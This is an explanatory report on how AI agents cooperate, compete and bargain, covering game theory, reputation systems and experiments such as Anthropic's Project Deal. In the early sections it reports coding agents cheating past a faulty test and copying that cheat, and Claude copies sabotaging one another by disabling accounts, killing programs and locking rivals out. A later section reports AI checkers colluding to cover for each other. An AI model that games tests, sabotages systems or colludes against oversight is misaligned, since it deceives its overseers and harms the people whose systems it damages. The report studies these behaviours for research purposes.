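Of the agents that cheated on the first problem, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had cheated, and 32% if it had seen no cheat.

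Vaid planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, although no code was labelled as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of that difference may come from what neighbours had in common, since seeing honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, from none to 14%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

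Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, which held it to 12% in the networks. Warnings worked less well when they came late. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

The models differed here too. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

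### Agents given conflicting jobs

In one experiment, Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model on one server. Each was instructed to translate the same program into a different programming language, and at first had no information about the others. Over four hours, each agent repeatedly found that its work had been undone.

Every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions, apologised in notes, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

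Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some runs, Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview locked the other agents out before reversing this and making peace. Their greater skill let them use force faster, and the eventual peace might not matter to a person whose server was locked in the meantime.

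Anthropic also tested agents that shared a goal. When searching the same code, forty-five agents working together found about as many security flaws per unit of computation as agents working separately. Writing a program together was harder, because one agent's changes could break another's. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

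Agents had even more trouble sharing information. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that pointed to the better one were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. The agents had every reason to cooperate, but they failed because they didn't press the facts that only they knew, or because the others gave those facts too little weight.

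### Do simple games predict behaviour at work?

Critics object that how agents play games defined by a table of points shows little about how they behave when they write code or place orders. The results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two Claude models that did worst in the server experiment, support the objection. They were the two most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, but when put on the same server as copies of themselves, they mostly fought to the end or to a stalemate.

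The two results are compatible. In a matrix game, the model learns from the prompt that there is another player, what that player did and what each outcome is worth. On the server, the agents had to discover all this, and they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. Even a faithful tit-for-tat player will fight if it mistakes the other side's first move for an attack. Cooperation rates in matrix games measure what a model does after the situation has been explained, but much of the difficulty at work is in understanding the situation.

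The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that current tests fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. It also describes an attack in which agents used exploits that others had posted on a shared message board, and which might have failed without them. Cooperation between agents can be bad for others, as in this attack and in price-fixing, which a later section covers.

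*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) is at least one study that directly compares how models behave in several economic games with how well teams of them do on scientific work under shared constraints. It finds that behavior in the games helps predict team performance, and it notes that earlier studies had not checked this. The finding applies best to teams with a common task, where holding back effort or resources resembles keeping one's money out of a shared fund. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for rival firms, or about three agents that don't yet know they are in a game.

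## What could make cooperation between AI agents reliable?

A firm whose purchasing agent deals with other firms' agents can't assume they will cooperate, because cooperation rates change with the model version and the prompt. The firm needs an arrangement under which even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. Repeated play can create this incentive, but constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and programs that learn the game by trial and error usually settle on it. Researchers have studied four other approaches: learning that anticipates how the other player will learn, programs that read each other's code, binding agreements, and reputation.

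### Learning that anticipates the other learner

An untrained program's moves don't depend on how its opponent treats it, so defecting against it earns more. When two such programs learn by playing each other, both therefore learn to defect. Neither accounts for how its own defections affect what the other learns.

*Opponent shaping* builds this into the learning rule. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had it raise this instead:

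$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\big).$$

The added term is the opponent's next learning step. $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ is the direction of policy change that raises the opponent's own reward fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Because this step depends on $\theta^1$, the learner can choose its policy partly for its effect on what the opponent learns. A policy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection moves the opponent's policy towards cooperation in its next step.

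Foerster and colleagues called the method LOLA and tried it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit for tat. When a LOLA learner was paired with an ordinary one, it got −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners. These learners knew each other's policies exactly. In a harder game, where players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour when they could see each other's policies, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

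The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment, a related method that needs less computation. It favours actions that help the opponent when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the opponent when the agent has done badly. A small Qwen model trained with this method learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged 2.96 points a round, whereas the same training without Advantage Alignment produced constant defection and 1.0 point.

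Piche and colleagues then trained new agents purely to beat a fixed opponent at a game in which two players talk and then divide some coins. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. The new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to insist that scissors beat rock, and the model accepted this and asked for less. The best reply the new agent found against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment was to cooperate, and a firm would want its own agent to have that effect. But two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and the training uses the other agent's rewards, which a rival firm is unlikely to share.

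The main objection is that a program able to steer another's learning can also steer it into being exploited. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one small language model to shape the behavior of another that learned in the ordinary way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up with 3.96 points a round and its opponent with 0.10, less than the 1 point it would have received from mutual defection. The shaper had cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The pair learned to cooperate in this game only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best result. In the stag hunt, adding a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96 without such a change.

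Two players that can exploit each other can end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks against each other in half their games and against randomly chosen fixed strategies in the rest. This variety forced each network to work out its opponent during the game and adapt, which also made it vulnerable to extortion. When two networks that had learned extortion met, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and they learned to cooperate. Networks that trained only against each other defected, as did networks that were told whom they were facing. An ordinary learner can't push back, so a player that shapes its behaviour has no such reason to share.

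### Programs that read each other

Cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, if each player submits a program and the programs can read each other before they choose. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this setting in 2004. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and this program: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. When both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection, and gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Nobody gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, which theorists call a *program equilibrium*. (Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium as well.)

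The construction is very brittle. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Two firms would have to agree on every character of the program beforehand.

One repair is for a program to look for a proof about what the other program does, whatever its text. Such a program cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it. If its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Two copies of the program will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement,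 because if it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the argument still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

A small change to such a program can let another program exploit it. Suppose a more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when it meets the cautious program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector,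 so it must defect while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

Another repair uses simulation. A program could simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in which the program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and simulates its opponent otherwise. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 runs on average, at a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. A program that always defects against this one gets a payoff of 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, while one that cooperates earns 3. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so the chain branches and the number of simulations can explode.

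Neither repair has worked on arbitrary code that a rival wrote. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models may change this, since they can read code that wasn't designed for formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. These are good results, but even at 88% accuracy, a player relying on the model's predictions would misjudge about one program in eight.

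The same researchers had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Copies told to deceive wrote feints into their code, but didn't score much more than their opponents. When successful types multiplied in a simulated population, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin-collecting game, a third type, told only to maximise its own score, took over. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but not likely.

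Glass replaced the code with strategies written in plain English. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether one player shares a sum with the other or keeps it. Rewording a document no longer breaks cooperation, although the model can misread it. Of nine strategies, the one that shares if and only if the other player would share with it came first, and the one that always keeps the sum came last. The mix of strategies favoured that result, because seven of the nine were conditional and only one shared with everybody. Because the model reads the strategy documents, a player could include a fake command in one, like the one in the Diplomacy experiments.

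All these methods assume that the program a player shows is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, the only equilibrium outcomes (without randomising) are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Testing a rival's agent from outside helps only if the agent can't tell a test from a real deal.

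### Contracts and mediators

A binding contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign an agreement that anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that player 2.5 points. The game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

With the transfer, defecting on a cooperator earns 2.5 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The transfer is a *side payment*, which moves points between the players without creating any. If both cooperate, no points move.

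A *mediator* is a third party to which each player may delegate its decision, and it requires no payments. Under a published rule, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the one who delegated if only one does. A player who delegates gets 3 if the other also delegates, and otherwise does just as well as by defecting. The rule works like Tennenholtz's program, except that the players need only check whether the other has delegated.

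In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these devices with repetition and reputation, using six language models and four dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. To choose a contract or mediator, each player proposed one, the group voted, and the winning proposal took effect. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved, first when all six were equally common and then after the more successful models had become more common.

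| Device | Equal mix of models | After successful models multiply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own partners' records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all these devices can support full cooperation, though the guarantee is weaker for the simpler form of reputation, so the differences come from how the models handled them. GPT-4o, the oldest model, often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. The last column is more encouraging for a world of competing firms, because with a contract or a mediator, selection removed the models that didn't understand the arrangement. Without a device, it removed the more cooperative models and left everyone worse off.

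In the experiment, software saw every action and moved the points automatically. Outside it, someone has to establish what each agent did and enforce any payment owed. It is hard to judge whether an agent has fulfilled a clause such as "deliver working code", even though the clause is easy to write in English. The players in most of these games also had equal positions, which businesses often don't. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents do poorly in asymmetric bargaining tasks, and tests contracts as a remedy, in forms ranging from formal terms to ordinary language.

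### Reputation, and why copying weakens it

Reputation gives agents a reason to cooperate, as repeated play does, even with partners they may never meet again. Each agent sees its partner's record and cooperates only if the record is good. This works only if records are accurate and agents keep the same identity over time.

With the usual payoffs, a cheat then rarely gains, because later partners defect on it. But if it can freely come back under a new name, it can get 5 every time. The community can respond by defecting on all newcomers for two rounds. A cheat that starts again then loses 4 (two rounds at 1 instead of 3), more than the 2 it gained by cheating, but every honest newcomer loses the same 4. The economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this loss from easily replaced pseudonyms, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts.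 They also found that giving everyone one free pseudonym that they can't replace avoids the loss.

Software makes the problem worse because it can automate the creation and coordination of many identities (*Tempting the Agent*, 2026). Checking that each account belongs to a different human doesn't directly help, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), because an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost.

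Copies can also praise one another, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. John Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation score that treats all raters alike can resist them, though some scores that start from particular trusted raters can.

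ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of ratings on all three blockchains it examined. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent. *AgentValve* (2026) quotes a median fee of $0.055 for posting a rating on Ethereum. It also reports that on two of three blockchains, removing suspect reviewers left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no ratings.

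Two defences look promising. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at the payments company Circle, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments outward from businesses the buyer already trusts, so praise from strangers counts for little. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule based on what similar buyers chose. Real attackers may be more inventive than simulated ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner count as one. This brings back the central authority that open registries were meant to avoid, but gives an injured party an identifiable person to sue.

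Even an accurate record may predict little if the owner can replace the model operating under that name. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment also used records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Extra information about earlier partners made matters worse, although it should have helped the models distinguish an agent that had cheated from one that had punished a cheat.

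### Threats, collusion and the case for cooperative skill

The ability to make binding commitments also lets an agent commit to unfair terms. In the game of programs that read each other, a player could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if the other program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. A victim who gives in averages 1.2 and one who refuses gets 1, so a selfish victim gives in. The extortionist then averages 4.2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that program games have a folk theorem like that of repeated games. This lopsided split is among the equilibria the theorem allows. The victim can defend itself by committing first to refuse unequal terms. Both sides then have a reason to commit early, and if both submit the extortionist's program, both defect and get 1.

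Successful cooperation can harm people outside the agreement. The two bread shops from the second section could sign a contract under which a shop that undercuts pays its rival $50 a week. Both would then charge $5 and earn $150 each instead of $100. Their combined gain of $100 would come from the 100 customers, who would each pay a dollar more. The section after next covers whether pricing programs reach such an outcome without a contract. Collusion can also defeat arrangements in which one AI system checks another. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means covering for each other, and find that the systems collude more when they can see more of one another.

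Researchers who want to build cooperative skill into AI agents argue that agents without it would be worse. Foerster and colleagues expected "disastrous outcomes" if learning agents entered society without reciprocity, and Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training did make language models greedy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training agents to be nice isn't enough, because an agent has duties to its principal. A purchasing agent that always splits the difference out of kindness gives away its employer's money, so cooperation has to come from terms that suit both sides.

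The case against is that nobody can give agents only the benign uses of this skill. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that shaping can serve exploitation as well as coordination, and Tewolde and colleagues advise caution with their own results because of the risk of collusion. Allan Dafoe and colleagues, who helped to found the field of cooperative AI, conceded in 2020 that better cooperation could harm those it excludes and that progress on it could also make coercion more effective.

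The strength of this objection depends on the device. It is strongest for opponent shaping, because the same training produced a fair partner in one experiment and an extortionist in another, and an outsider who sees only the moves may struggle to tell the two apart. It is weaker for contracts, because a court or a platform can read the terms and refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement. Readable programs fall in between. Regulators could inspect them too, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, but only if the agents must show their code to regulators as well as to each other.

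## What happens when AI agents bargain for people?

A purchasing agent that haggles over a price has to both cooperate and compete. Both sides gain if they reach a deal, but every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller. Firms already use software for this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites Walmart, whose automated systems make binding contracts with thousands of suppliers. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies are still working out how much authority such agents should have.

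### How two sides split the gains from a sale

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would sell it for 40 dollars or more, and a buyer would pay up to 70. The difference of 30 dollars is the *surplus*, the amount the two gain in total from a sale. At a price of 55 each gains 15, and at 65 the seller gains 25 and the buyer 5. Any price between the limits leaves both better off, so the limits alone don't determine the price.

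Usually neither side knows the other's limit, which gives both a reason to exaggerate. If the seller insists on at least 60 and the buyer on at most 50, they make no deal and lose the whole 30. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no rules for voluntary trade can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

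An early offer affects the price because it gives the other side a clue about the offerer's limit and a number to bargain from. If the buyer opens at 45 and the two meet halfway, a seller who asked for 65 gets 55, and one who asked for 85 gets 65. But the higher request may drive the buyer away. A buyer who opens at 60 gives up any chance of paying less.

Patience matters too. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which the two sides know each other's limits and take turns making offers. Each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal, by a factor $\delta_s$ for the seller and $\delta_b$ for the buyer. Let $x$ be the seller's gain when the seller makes the offer, and $y$ the seller's gain when the buyer does. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

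$$y = \delta_s x, \qquad 30 - x = \delta_b(30 - y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 30\,\frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}.$$

If a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by a fifth for each side, both discount factors are 0.8. The price is 56.67 if the seller makes the first offer and 53.33 if the buyer does. If delay reduces the value by only a twentieth for the seller ($\delta_s = 0.95$) and the buyer's factor stays at 0.8, the price is 65 when the seller goes first. The two still agree immediately, because both can work out how much they would lose by waiting.

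An *outside option* is what a player can get by walking away. Suppose both sides are equally impatient again, the seller goes first, and another shop has an equally good bicycle for 60. The buyer was going to pay only 56.67, so a threat to leave isn't believable and the price stays the same. If the other bicycle costs 50, the seller has to match it. A simpler rule, from John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, gives each side what it could get elsewhere and splits the remaining gain equally, which gives a price of 45. In a 1989 experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues, people's behaviour was closer to the first prediction than to the equal split.

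Language-model agents respond to some of the same pressures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with nine models and found that the patience set in each agent's prompt strongly affected the split. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus, which would put the bicycle's price at about 58.60. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested older models and found that buyers' agents did worse against a seller with no competitors, as the theory would suggest.

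### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its employees' AI agents traded real belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude first interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

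Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Anthropic told them which market was real only after they had answered a survey about all four.

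The stronger model got better prices as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same person for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus's asking price was $60 and several bidders raised it to $65, while Haiku's was $40 and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku.

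Some of the raw averages exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference for identical items, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items traded.

The employees didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could people sometimes noticing when they have a weaker agent, and the survey was too small to rule that out.

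The price difference is better supported. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same items across markets, so the difference doesn't merely reflect which people had Opus. The estimate may still be somewhat too high, because Anthropic could compare prices only for completed deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

We can't tell from a market of colleagues how large the advantage would be elsewhere. The employees volunteered, most of the goods were cheap, and nobody had much reason to trick a co-worker's agent, while a landlord or a car dealer might have a strong reason to trick a customer's. All the agents also came from one company, which charges more for the better-performing of the two models.

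### What larger experiments add

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers whose agents were told to do this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because these sellers had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

In a much larger competition, an agent's manner did matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had people write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, a summary of the results for MIT, reports that warm agents generally did better, while aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but more often ended without a deal. The two findings may differ because the competitors refined their prompts, whereas Project Deal's participants gave their instructions in one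 short interview.

*PieArena* (2026) compares more than 25,000 negotiations by language-model agents with 167 sessions involving people at an elite business school. Several models matched or beat the students. This is good evidence that frontier models can handle a structured business negotiation, though experienced negotiators might do better than students.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail experiments in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because profit is only a small part of a price. A shop that buys an item for $90 and sells it for $98 instead of $100 gets 2% less for it but loses 20% of its profit.

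On December 5, 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The university calls the results some of the clearest yet on which system wins and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). But the announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, or explain why it won, so it doesn't help anyone choose an agent.

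Even a full ranking might be of limited use, because an agent's results depend on its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests the idea that a model's advantage depends on the pairing by matching GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max against one another as both buyer and seller. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, so the models differed in how they divided the surplus, not in whether they reached a deal.

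### Choosing an agent is also a game

If the best agent depends on the other side's agent, choosing one is itself a strategic decision. Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer each choose between an easygoing agent and a tough one. Two easygoing agents split the surplus equally. A tough agent gets 22 of the 30 from an easygoing one, but two tough agents agree only one time in five. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the average gain of the row player first:

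| | Easygoing | Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 15, 15 | 8, 22 |
| Tough | 22, 8 | 3, 3 |

Each side wants a tough agent if the other has an easygoing one, and an easygoing agent if the other has a tough one. Game theorists call this *Chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Here a tough agent is the better choice only if the chance that the other side also has one is below 7/12, or about 58%.

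*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of choice with ten open models and five games, including Chicken. The best model changed from game to game. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, 49 out of 100, in a game where two firms decide how much to produce, but it was near the bottom in Chicken. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the two smallest models, won Chicken. It never dared the other driver and scored 87.5, while the 8B version dared in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6.

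The researchers then tested programs that choose a model each round without knowing which model the opponent is using. A simple method called *Thompson sampling* did best. It picks each model with roughly the probability that it is the best one, judging by the results so far. It beat more elaborate methods, including a language model that reflected on past rounds, but still did worse than using the best single model throughout. It also had 300 rounds to learn from, whereas someone selling a bicycle has only one. None of the five games involved haggling, and all ten models were well below the frontier, so the results are of little help in choosing an agent for a negotiation.

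If a buyer and a seller both pay for a stronger model, their price advantages nearly cancel. In Project Deal, a stronger agent raised the price by $2.68 for a seller and lowered it by $2.45 for a buyer, so the price rises by only about 23 cents when both upgrade. Either would still lose by going back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma unless stronger agents also find worthwhile deals that weaker ones miss. Opus's extra deals suggest that they might, but some of those deals may have been ones that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

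### Bad bargaining and the wrong aim

An agent can let its principal down by bargaining badly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's lunchroom, where employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, it also passed up an offer of $100 for an item worth $15. Models have improved a great deal since then.

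An agent can also bargain well for something its principal doesn't want. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The Stanford article describes an agent that negotiated an iPhone's price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought it, although the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, tried to separate these two failures. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about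 the people they represented.

Bad bargaining and pursuing the wrong aim need different remedies. A stronger model may fix bad bargaining, as it seems to have done in Project Deal. When Anthropic reran the book markets dozens of times, the choice of model again affected results more than the instructions did. But a better negotiator with the wrong aim may buy more things its principal doesn't want. Longer interviews and checking with the principal before closing a deal would help with this.

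Ordinary software can also enforce a price limit. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between language models and other kinds of negotiating program, in which software gives each language model its exact limits and checks that every offer obeys the rules. Such a check would have stopped the iPhone purchase but not the snowboard purchase.

### When many shoppers use assistants

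Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that an AI assistant can make the whole market less competitive even if it finds better products for one shopper. The question is becoming practical. They note that Amazon's shopping service now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its software can buy some of them on a customer's behalf.

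The model has three products, of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform sells two of them, and shoppers without AI compare only those two. An AI assistant has access to all three and shows each shopper the two that suit them best, given the prices. Each firm has to charge everyone the same price.

Suppose the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products. Without AI, the middle-quality firm can charge $40 and sell to 50 shoppers who care about quality, or charge $30 and also win 30 shoppers who care less. If its costs are zero, it charges $30, because that earns $2,400 instead of $2,000. If an AI assistant then shows those 30 shoppers the cheap, low-quality product as well, the middle-quality firm would have to charge everyone $20 to keep them, which would earn only $1,600. It gives them up and raises its price to $40. The high-quality firm then faces a more expensive rival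 and can raise its price too. These numbers are invented, but this is how an accurate assistant can soften competition in the model.

An assistant can also leave a shopper worse off by changing which products the shopper compares. Guo and colleagues assume that people pay too much attention to either price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally between two products. Suppose the best product is worth $100 to a shopper and costs $60, while the cheapest is worth $30 and costs $20. The difference in quality stands out, so the shopper buys the best product and gains $40. An assistant then replaces the cheapest product with a middling one that is worth $65 and costs $30, and the best product's price falls to $55. The best product is now a better deal, and the assistant correctly ranks it first. But the difference in price now stands out, so the shopper may buy the middling product and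 gain only $35.

This mistake disappears if an AI agent chooses the product and the shopper only approves the purchase. Prices can still rise, because the agent gives quality its full value, which lets a high-quality firm charge more. In either case, shoppers as a group may gain or lose, depending on which products the platform sells and how much they differ in quality.

The model assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper values quality. Project Swap's agents knew far less, and real sellers may use algorithms to set their prices, which the next section covers. The result is therefore a reason to check how prices change after assistants spread, not a forecast that prices will rise.

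### What an agent owes each side

Developers are still deciding how hard an agent should push for its principal. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) adds that the company is doing this before it deploys its own agents to negotiate.

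Lawyers' rules allow more bluffing than many people expect. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not lie to the other side about an important fact, but an official comment says that statements about what price a client would accept don't ordinarily count as such facts. The bicycle seller's lawyer could therefore probably say that the seller wants at least 60, but couldn't invent a rival buyer who had offered 65. A developer could hold its agents to a stricter standard, allowing them to keep the limit of 40 secret but not to misstate it. This may put the seller at a disadvantage, because if everyone knows the agent never bluffs, its refusal to answer a question about the limit can itself be a clue.

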